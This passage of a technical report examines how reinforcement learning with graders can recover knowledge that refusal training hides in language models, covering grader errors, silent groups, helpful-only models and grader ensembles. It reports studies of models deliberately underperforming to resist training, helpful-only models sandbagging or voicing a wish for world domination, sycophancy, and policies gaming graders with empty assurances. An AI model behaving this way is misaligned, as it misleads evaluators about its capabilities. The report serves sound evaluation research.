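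A grader's score can overstate a policy's accuracy most when that accuracy is low. Zhou notes that the share of answers a grader accepts can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy stayed at 20 percent and the gap reached 74 of a possible 80 percentage points.

The share recovered and the jailbreak tax can give very different impressions of the same model. The share recovered equals 1 minus the tax if the refusing model gets nothing right and the trained model refuses nothing. But the tax ignores questions that the model still refuses. One of Nikolić and colleagues' methods with the lowest tax drew answers to fewer than 20 percent of the biology questions. A method that gets answers to only 20 percent of the questions, but at the original accuracy, has a tax of zero and recovers only a fifth of what was hidden.

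Multiple-choice questions can also make recovery look better than it is. Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 79.2 percent of the biology questions correctly, and random guessing among four options would score 25 percent. A model that went from refusing every question to guessing on every question would appear to recover 32 percent of the lost accuracy without using any knowledge of biology. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the score expected from guessing, or by asking for written answers.

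The formula is also reliable only when the original model's accuracy is much higher than the refusing model's. If the refusals had lowered accuracy only from 80 to 70 percent, a two-point error in the final measurement would change the share recovered by 20 percentage points.

A share above 100 percent may be chance, as the 101 percent for grafting probably was, but training can also take a model past its original score. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) looked at factual questions that models from three families had failed to answer in any of 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning gradually raised their success on these questions, which suggests that the models already held some of the facts. The original model's accuracy can therefore understate its knowledge.

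A useful fifth run would give the original model the same training with the answer key. In the algebra example, if this raised the original model's accuracy from 80 to 88 percent, the key-trained model's 76 percent would be a recovery of 86 percent instead of 95.

### The closest published comparison

None of the studies cited here ran all four arms on a model made to refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues had no arm with a reference-free grader. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* compared a grader's reward with a reward for true correctness, but its policies had not learned to refuse.

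The closest match is *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, which compared an answer key with several graders in 814 training runs. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer short trivia questions or say "I don't know". A reply earned 1 if the grader accepted it, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 if it was "I don't know". The researchers then recalculated these rewards on new questions using the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. On PopQA, a collection of questions about well-known people, places and works, the results were:

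| Source of the reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | 65.3 |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| Grader with the reference answer | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Same grader without it, normal setting | 81.7 | 65.5 |
| Same grader without it, strict | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| Same grader without it, very strict | 69.0 | 66.9 |

The strict grader accepted half of the untrained model's answers, and the very strict one accepted 35 percent. For both models, the grader did best when it could see the reference answer. Without the reference, the grader on its normal setting accepted so many wrong answers that the policies did not learn to abstain. Stricter settings helped Qwen somewhat but left Llama worse than before training. In one of the six strict runs with Qwen, the policy ended up answering "I don't know" to every question, and the average excludes that run.

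These models began by answering questions, so the experiment does not measure recovery from refusal. It did, however, accidentally suppress some knowledge. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with the very strict grader, it said "I don't know" when asked about 98 percent of them, even though none of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented that reply, the model gave the correct capital for 94 percent of those it had refused.

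Reference-free grading could therefore hide some of the knowledge an evaluator is trying to bring out. The loss did not show in overall accuracy or refusal rate, so the fourth arm of the experiment should report results separately for each kind of question.

The study also gives some support to testing on new questions, because the best-informed graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred outside the training set. So at least for short facts, a large gain on new questions would probably come from what the policy already knew.

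Training with an answer key can go wrong too. On NQ-open, a third collection of questions, the key rejected 37 to 39 percent of the correct answers because they did not match its short reference answers. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy answering every question with "I don't know." When the researchers made those policies answer, only 4 percent of the answers were right, compared with 26 percent before training, so training had damaged their knowledge as well as hiding it. The key in the third arm has to accept correct answers in different wordings, or the experiment will make the reference-free grader look better than it is.

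### From algebra to hazardous subjects

A result from a stand-in task applies to a hazardous subject only if the two are alike in the ways that affect recovery. The two may differ in how deeply training has hidden the knowledge. Stand-in models often learn to hide an ability in a short round of fine-tuning at the end, which may hide it only weakly. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that light password training did not lock its model at all. The model behaved like an average of its intended behaviour with the password and without it. A recovery method could easily succeed on such a model and fail on one with a stronger lock.

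Greenblatt and colleagues tested this concern with models of only 18 million parameters that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Some models learned to hide half of the functions from the start of training, and others learned to hide them only in a later round of fine-tuning. The first group needed two to four times as much data as the second to unlock the hidden functions. Neither group needed many demonstrations, but results from such small models on a toy task are weak evidence about a large model's safety training.

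Reinforcement learning does not always restore hidden abilities. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity or AI research tasks while working normally on others. Reinforcement learning did not restore the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on benign examples quickly did. If the same happened in the four-arm experiment, both trained models might stay near the refusing model's score even though they still had the knowledge.

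EvilMath seems more realistic because it uses a commercial model's safety training, although that training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse harmful themes, not to withhold arithmetic. A model that has learned to withhold particular facts about pathogens might behave differently. It might also lack those facts if the developer removed them from its training text, so a failure to recover them could mean that there was nothing to find. In a stand-in task, researchers know that the original model had the knowledge, so a failure means that the method missed it.

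The grader's expertise may differ even more between algebra and virology. Many graders can solve school algebra or at least check a solution. Training with such a grader and no reference answers might recover almost all the hidden algebra knowledge, yet the same grader might reward invented details in virology. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that even in mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter grader was 16 percent more accurate with reference answers than without them. It also found that how much a policy improved depended on how far the grader's ability exceeded the policy's. An evaluator looking for rare knowledge may have no grader more capable than the policy.

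A better stand-in would be a harmless subject that the grader knows poorly. One candidate is the solar-cell statistics used by Han and colleagues, whose small graders accepted about half of the wrong answers when they had no answer key. The policy would have to know the subject better than the grader, or training would have nothing to recover. If reference-free training recovered most of the lost accuracy under those conditions, the result would be much better evidence about hazardous subjects than success in algebra.

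Answer length matters as well, because a long procedure can fail at any step. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and the original model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the recovered model 95 percent. If the errors are independent, the original model gets the whole procedure right 82 percent of the time and the recovered model 36 percent. The recovered model would then have 96 percent of the original's accuracy on a test of single steps, but 44 percent on a test of whole procedures.

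Zhu and colleagues found some signs that jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all their models, the average loss was 12.0 percent on the biology questions that needed the least reasoning and 21.8 percent on the science questions that needed the most. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent on average. The team treats the link with reasoning as suggestive because it had only five sets of questions, which also differed in other ways.

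In the password-locked models, however, demonstrations unlocked long-answer skills more easily than the ability to answer exam questions. Getting a model to attempt long answers again may be easy even if getting every step right is not. Programming is a good stand-in for studying both, because tests can check a long program as a whole. Laboratory procedures have no such automatic check, so a reference-free grader would have to judge them from the text.

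## Why can training miss knowledge that the model has?

Unlike researchers using a stand-in task, an evaluator testing a hazardous subject doesn't know beforehand what the model can do. If the grader's scores stay near zero throughout training, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may know a great deal that training failed to bring out.

### When every answer is a refusal

Suppose a policy that refuses geometry refuses the hexagon question in all eight of its sampled answers. The grader gives every answer 0. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, proves that a group with equal scores provides no learning signal. Only the KL penalty, if the run uses one, can then change the policy, and it usually pulls the policy toward the refusing model that training started from.

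Let p be the probability that a single answer is a real attempt rather than a refusal. If the answers are independent, all G answers in a group are refusals with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance that a group contains an attempt = 1 − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.01 and G = 8, this is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8 percent. The other 92 percent of groups teach the policy nothing. The chance falls quickly as attempts become rarer:

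| Chance that one answer is an attempt | Chance that a group of 8 contains an attempt | Expected number in 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 5,700 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 770 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 80 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 8 |

How to interpret a flat curve depends on how often the model attempts an answer. If 1 percent of answers were attempts, 10,000 groups would include hundreds with an attempt. An accepted attempt among seven refusals gets an advantage of about +2.65, and because all questions share the same parameters, reinforcing it can make attempts more likely on other questions too. A flat curve would then be surprising, and the evaluator might suspect that the grader was rejecting the attempts. If only 0.01 percent of answers were attempts, a flat curve would be unsurprising however much the model knew.

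Reading a few answers can't show which of these cases applies. If an evaluator reads 64 answers and finds only refusals, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 refusals in a row.

Groups with equal rewards are also common when a model doesn't refuse at all. Bay and Yearick (2026) call these silent groups in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If p is now the chance that the grader accepts an answer, a group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, because rewards are equal when every answer succeeds or every answer fails. They applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. With eight answers per group, 44 percent of groups would be silent, and even with 64 answers, 17 percent would be. The model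 had failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 percent of the problems and succeeded every time on 7.2 percent. A high share of silent groups shows that the model is learning little, but the evaluator still has to read the answers to find out why.

### Safety training as a limit on exploration

This kind of reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the policy learns only from its own answers. Safety training makes some answers very unlikely, so it limits what later training can reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied this limit in 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

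Their policies talked to simulated users in three settings, none of which tested refused knowledge. The policies acted as a life coach for people with problems such as substance abuse, a general chatbot advising people who were considering a harmful habit, and a chatbot answering political questions. A grader predicted how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users wanted encouragement or agreement, so a policy could please them by endorsing a bad decision or echoing their politics. The team measured how much more a policy endorsed or echoed these users than the others.

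In the life-coach setting, larger models learned this harmful behaviour less (the rank correlation with size was −0.84). To test whether size was the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had not had chat and safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour. They conclude that safety training, rather than size, had protected the larger chat models by making harmful replies too rare for the reward to reinforce.

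The explanation is plausible, but this comparison covers only two base models in one setting, and base models lack instruction-following training as well as safety training. The limit also depended heavily on the setting. In the other two, larger models behaved worse, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The team traced much of the difference between the two advice settings to whether the instructions told the model to act as a therapist and whether it had to infer from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval. An evaluator therefore can't assume that safety training limits exploration equally in two hazardous subjects, or even under two sets of instructions for the same subject.

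The limit can also disappear late in a run. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smaller Qwen models. It would have seemed resistant if training had stopped halfway.

A policy can also gain reward without producing the behaviour that safety training suppresses. In the two advice settings, replies that asked the user questions tended to score higher, and larger models in the life-coach setting found comparatively safe ways to please the user. The same could happen in a test of hazardous knowledge if the grader gives partial credit for general overviews. The policy would stop refusing and its score would rise, but it might never write the specific details the evaluator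 is testing for.

In all these cases, training misses knowledge without the model intentionally resisting. In experiments that Jang and colleagues published in April 2026, models built to resist this kind of training also managed to do so.

### How false rejections remove correct answers

Even when the policy answers correctly, the grader still has to mark the answer as correct. Suppose the question is whether 0.999… (repeating) equals 1. It does, but a grader that makes a common mistake might accept only "slightly less than 1". In a group with two answers of each kind, both correct answers would get an advantage of −1 and both wrong ones +1, so training would teach a policy that could answer correctly to stop doing so.

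Training can make a correct method rare even if the grader rejects it only some of the time. Suppose a policy solves quadratic equations with the standard formula 80 percent of the time and by factoring 20 percent of the time, always correctly. The grader accepts 90 percent of the answers that use the formula but only 40 percent of those that use factoring, rejecting the others as too brief. With the KL coefficient β at 0.2, the best policy multiplies the original ratio of formula to factoring answers by exp(0.5 / 0.2), or about 12. Factoring falls from 20 percent of the answers to 2 percent.

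This does little harm in algebra, because the policy can reach the same result by the other method. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a similar result in an experiment on sums of decimal numbers. They altered an otherwise perfect checker so that it rejected correct answers with a common style of mathematical formatting. The false rejections delayed learning until the policy stopped using that formatting. It then learned normally and eventually scored about as well as a policy trained with the unaltered checker.

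The outcome could be much worse if the grader rejects the content of an answer. A policy can write 720 degrees in another format, but it can't replace a correct, little-known fact with a different correct fact that the grader accepts. If the grader always rejects that fact, the policy can gain reward only from wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader rejects those too, the group provides no training signal. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, the policy could also reply "I don't know", and false rejections trained it to give that reply for facts it knew.

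False rejections happen even with simple checks against an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability question whose key contained 448/15625. A rule-based checker rejected the answer 0.028672, which is exactly equal. The checker rejected 52 correct answers among 500 responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

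A grader without an answer key can make most of its false rejections on the questions that matter most to an evaluator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. One reference-free grader in the review rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent to the hardest quarter. At the higher rate, a policy that answers correctly in 1 percent of attempts would have a correct answer accepted in about 4 percent of groups of eight attempts, compared with 8 percent if the grader made no false rejections.

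The true figure could be lower still, because that calculation assumes the grader judges each answer independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relation, and 1 means the checker always treated all eight alike). A checker that rejects one correct answer is therefore likely to reject others in the group for the same reason, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

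### Side effects in helpful-only models

An evaluator might try to avoid these problems by using a helpful-only model, which should attempt every question. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (June 2026) tested whether existing helpful-only models behave as intended. The researchers, from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, examined helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B modified to stop refusing.

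Some helpful-only models still refused harmful requests. Sonnet 4.5 often did, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. If an evaluator counts these refusals as wrong answers, the model will seem to know less than it does. Leaving them out can also distort the result, because the remaining questions may be less sensitive.

A model can stop refusing questions but still evade them, which is harder to notice. The developer of the Qwen models had trained them to avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21 percent of the team's questions on these topics and gave the Party's framing on another 72.5 percent. The modified version refused none but gave the Party's framing on 96.5 percent. An evaluator who counted only refusals would think the modification had worked perfectly, and one who read the answers might wrongly conclude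 that the model didn't know the facts.

Several models also showed broader misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour well beyond complying with harmful requests. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 was much milder, usually expressing only a wish for fewer restrictions. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported a misalignment score of 7 percent for a helpful-only GPT-4o and found that further training on harmless data could raise such scores up to threefold. An evaluator who keeps training a helpful-only model may therefore change more than its willingness to answer.

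Misalignment can affect a capability test by making the model stop trying. The helpful-only team gave models simple arithmetic problems along with information that a high score would interfere with an assigned goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected its premise. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often. So in tests such as Anthropic's on influence campaigns, a low score from a helpful-only Claude Opus 5 is reassuring only if the model was trying.

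All the models except helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 tended to support users who expressed delusions, which is a form of *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). On a knowledge test, a sycophantic model might go along with a mistake in the question. If asked why a hexagon's angles add up to 900 degrees, for example, it could invent a derivation even though it knows the sum is 720. The same tendency would make it bad at grading answers that are confident but wrong.

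Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also had an incoherent character. They complied with harmful requests, then often expressed regret and disowned their answers when a user asked about them. This could distort any multi-turn test. If an evaluator asks the model to check its work, it may withdraw a correct answer because the request was harmful, and the evaluator may mistake this for uncertainty about the facts.

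The team reproduced many of these faults by training three other models simply to comply. Control runs with the same amount of harmless data did not produce severe misalignment, which suggests the compliance training caused it. But the team found that most of the faults are avoidable. Models trained to have a coherent helpful-only character still complied but showed much less misalignment and regret. Sycophancy largely remained, and some of these models deliberately underperformed more often than before. An evaluator therefore has to test each helpful-only model for these faults before relying on its scores.

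### Signs of ignorance, withholding and a failed run

An evaluator who sees a flat training curve should first check whether the model had anything to learn from. *What Broke & Why* is a self-published handbook based on one practitioner's training runs (Verma, 2026). When the reward stays at zero, Verma recommends first checking whether rewards differ within groups, whether the program that extracts the final answer is working, and any separate reward for the answer's format. If the reward is above zero but the share of solved problems stays flat, Verma suggests asking whether the model is capable of the task at all.

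The answers themselves and a few checks outside the training run can narrow the explanation further:

| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nearly all answers are refusals, and nearly all groups have equal rewards | A failed run, which is no evidence of ignorance |
| The grader or the extraction program rejects correct answers to harmless questions | A failed run |
| The same procedure doesn't recover a harmless ability that the model is known to have | A failed run, or an unsuitable method |
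| The model refuses an open question but picks the right option well above chance | Withholding |
| The model refuses a request but answers it correctly in neutral wording | Withholding |
| Refusals have disappeared, but the answers stay vague where the model is specific on harmless subjects | Possible withholding |
| The model makes specific attempts and rewards differ within groups, but the answers stay wrong | Ignorance, deliberately flawed answers or a grader that rewards errors |

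More than one explanation can apply, since a run often fails because the model is withholding its answers. Ignorance is the hardest to establish, because the evaluator has to rule out both withholding and a failed run. The evidence for ignorance is fairly good when the model attempts the questions, the grader recognises correct answers on similar material, the same procedure works on a stand-in task, and the model does no better than chance on multiple-choice questions.

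Even many sincere attempts can miss something the model knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) collected 1,000 answers from language models to each of a set of harmless factual questions, and for 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. It also scored candidate answers using the models' internal states. For 9 percent of all the questions, the scores ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Recognising an answer is easier than writing it, so these models might not have been able to use what they knew. Still, an evaluator who treated 1,000 wrong answers as proof of ignorance would have overlooked some knowledge on about one in six of the questions with no correct answers.

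## Do several graders catch what one misses?

Training can reinforce wrong answers that a grader accepts and suppress correct answers that it rejects. One remedy is a *grader ensemble*, in which several graders score each answer and a formula combines their scores into one reward. If the graders make different mistakes, the others should reject a wrong answer that one accepts.

### Four ways to combine scores

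The simplest way to combine the graders' scores is to take their mean. If the median is used instead, a single extreme grader has little effect. If the minimum is used, an answer does well only if every grader rates it highly. A fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation of the scores, from the mean.

Suppose three graders rate three answers to the question "How many diagonals does a hexagon have?" The correct answer is nine. The ratings are invented and run from 0 to 10.

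| Answer | Ratings | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Wrong, overrated by one grader | 10, 5, 4 | 6.3 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, overrated by all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

The mean puts the second answer slightly ahead of the correct one, while the other three rules put it behind. All four rules put the third answer first because the graders agree about it.

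Strict rules also reject more correct answers. If each of three graders independently rejects 10 percent of correct answers, 27 percent of correct answers will be rejected by at least one grader. The problem is worse for rare knowledge. If only one of the three graders can recognize a rare fact as correct, the other two may both give the correct answer a low score, which makes the median and the minimum low too. The mean still gives the answer partial credit.

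### When a fifth of the errors are shared

Suppose each of three graders accepts 30 percent of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20 percent of wrong answers get past all three graders, perhaps because they repeat a misconception that is common in the text the graders learned from. Each grader also accepts 12.5 percent of the remaining wrong answers, independently of the others. Its false acceptance rate is still 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125, or 30 percent, so testing the graders one at a time would reveal no difference from the first case. But the share that all three accept is now

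0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ = 0.2016

or about 20 percent. Requiring unanimity removes a third of the errors that a single grader would accept, when it would have removed nine-tenths of them if the errors were independent. More graders with the same blind spot wouldn't help, because even a hundred of them would all accept that 20 percent.

A false acceptance rate of 20 percent is still better than 30, but training changes which wrong answers the policy gives. Suppose the reward is 1 if every grader accepts an answer and 0 otherwise, and that the graders accept all correct answers and never change their verdict on an answer. With the KL coefficient β at 0.2, the best policy multiplies the probability of an accepted answer, relative to a rejected one, by exp(1 / 0.2), or about 148. The result depends on how often the policy was right to begin with:

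| Graders | Correct after training, starting from 50% | Correct after training, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77% | 27% |
| Three with independent errors | 97% | 77% |
| Three that share a fifth of their wrong answers | 83% | 35% |

When the graders share errors, training raises the proportion of the policy's wrong answers that get past all three from 20 to 97 percent, because it removes nearly all the wrong answers that at least one grader could recognise. But shared errors earn the same reward as correct answers, so a policy that starts with 10 percent correct answers and 18 percent shared errors still gives nearly two shared errors for every correct answer after training.

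### Ensembles of reward models

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles during optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same set of preference labels from the larger model, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

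The team first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The true score never declined when they combined the models' scores by taking the minimum or by applying a penalty based on variance, but it did decline when they took the mean and the labels were noisy. All three rules ended well ahead of the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

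Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty to stop it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each of three model sizes, the Google team pretrained five language models from scratch, then fine-tuned each five times for every task. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model. The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on familiar data. Their scores differed more on answers from a policy trained against one of them, especially if they had been pretrained separately.

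Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, the largest of these ensembles picked summaries that a bigger reward model preferred to the original policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for the average single model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. Taking the mean usually worked best or nearly best, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

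Even in the better ensembles, the members shared faults that the policies exploited. A chat policy came to write about half its answers as lists, compared with only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The result for factual accuracy is the most relevant to measuring knowledge, because a vague text makes fewer claims that could be false. All the members rewarded vagueness, and the ensembles gave only small gains on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same mistaken way when a policy moves far from their training data.

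### Are today's graders more independent?

Those reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same preferences. An evaluator today could combine general-purpose models from several companies, which might seem more likely to make different mistakes. Researchers test this by measuring the correlation ρ between graders' errors. They then convert it to an effective number of independent graders:

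n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A panel of n graders counts as n independent graders if their votes are uncorrelated, and as one if their votes are perfectly correlated. This number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate they are. In the invented example with shared errors, the correlation between votes across wrong answers is 0.58, so the three graders count as about 1.4.

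Real graders' errors can be just as closely correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better response in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three also counted as about 1.4 independent graders, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Nine graders with that correlation would count as only 1.6.

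Choosing graders from different companies made little difference. The average correlation between leading models from different providers was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find higher correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. So an evaluator who replaces weak graders with strong ones may get fewer errors but more overlap among those that remain.

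Strong and weak graders were less correlated, at only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of graders doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right on 91.5 percent of the pairs, slightly below the 93.3 percent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved without the others. On a second dataset, where the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did better than those three, with 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent.

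If a mistake affects only some of the graders, the average measured correlation may fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the panel on a small set of trusted examples before choosing a voting rule. For hazardous questions, these examples would be as hard to obtain as the rest of the answer key.

### Does a jury beat its best member?

A majority vote of several graders may not be more accurate than the best single grader. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of questions, the models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two other sets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

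All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such question on average, and the jury would then have been right about 94 percent of the time on the main set. Even when the jury was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 percent of the time. Giving more weight to the better models closed at most 11 percent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. The questions come from a collection designed to study human disagreement, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Results could differ for questions about facts with one correct answer.

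A panel of graders sometimes outperforms all of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 graders, each a combination of model and prompt. The panel beat every individual grader, even though the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

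Graders with very different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three ordinary language models with two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Juries that took the median verdict were never significantly more accurate than their best member.

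Most of Jev's confident errors on items with several human ratings occurred where the raters disagreed, and the graders may have lacked conventions that the raters knew. The repeated errors therefore don't always mean the models misread an answer in the same way. But a policy in training would benefit from any shared verdict that departs from the correct standard, whatever the cause.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

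A penalty for disagreement works only if the graders disagree about wrong answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each grader's error into a part c that all J graders share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Suppose the shared part has a variance of 1 and each grader's own part has a variance of 4. The error variance is 5 with one grader, 2 with four and 1.04 with a hundred, and it never falls below 1. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula, so the graders could agree closely even if they were all badly wrong.

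If three graders rate an answer 9, the answer may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and all three may have overrated it by five points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no formula for combining them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove that an evaluator also needs an outside measure of quality or some further assumption about the errors.

They also compared six rules for using five graders to pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small model wrote the answers, and about 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer. Depending on the rule, the graders picked a correct answer for only 7.5 to 10.8 percent of the problems, and no rule was clearly better than the plain mean. However, averaging produced less inflated scores than the best single grader did.

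A policy trained against an ensemble can learn to exploit these shared errors. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics without an answer key. When the policy graded itself, its accuracy at first rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, nearly matching a run with the correct answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that its conclusion was the only logical one.

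The researchers then used four graders: the policy itself and frozen models from three other families. The reward was the average log probability the graders gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. This is stricter than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three graders gave 90 percent and the fourth gave 1 percent, the reward would be the same as if all four had given 29 percent. The reward rose more smoothly than with one grader, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found phrasing that most of the graders accepted.

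Giving one grader a few correct answers helped more than adding three graders. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single grader the correct answers to 1 percent of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10 percent it stayed stable. The known answers came from the same subject as the rest of the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether known answers in mathematics would make a grader more reliable in chemistry.

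### Critics that look for one error

Another approach is to have the second model find a specific mistake and use something more reliable to verify whether it is real. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find such mistakes alongside the policy. One failed check is enough to show that an answer is not fully correct, so the critic only needs to find the check most likely to fail.

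The policy writes several answers to a question. For each one, the critic names a claim that is probably wrong or, if the answer is a program, a test it will probably fail. An outside validator checks only that point. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy 0 if the validator confirms the error, and the rewards are reversed if it doesn't. Both models are trained on these rewards, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses as the policy improves.

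For example, a critic reading the claim that a hexagon has 6 × 3 = 18 diagonals might object that this counts each diagonal twice. Drawing the hexagon and counting its diagonals would show whether the objection is correct.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using Wikipedia to check the facts. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7 percent, and a reward model with no outside check gave 72.3 percent. In programming, where the validator checked proposed test cases, the method raised the average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 percent. A method that ran many more tests scored 55.9 percent.

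The critic becomes more valuable as errors become rarer. Before training, about a third of the facts in the eight-sentence biographies were wrong, so checking one at random would often have found an error. After training, only about one in nine was wrong.

Two further experiments used the smaller Qwen3-4B. In the first, the team replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the share of correct facts fell slightly, from 61.9 to 60.7 percent. In the second, the team kept the real validator but stopped training the critic. The share of correct facts rose to 82.5 percent, slightly above the 81.7 percent reached when the critic kept learning. But the policy achieved this partly by writing less. The average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas it rose to 21.6 when the critic kept learning. An evaluator who looked only at the share of correct facts would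 have preferred the policy that revealed less knowledge.

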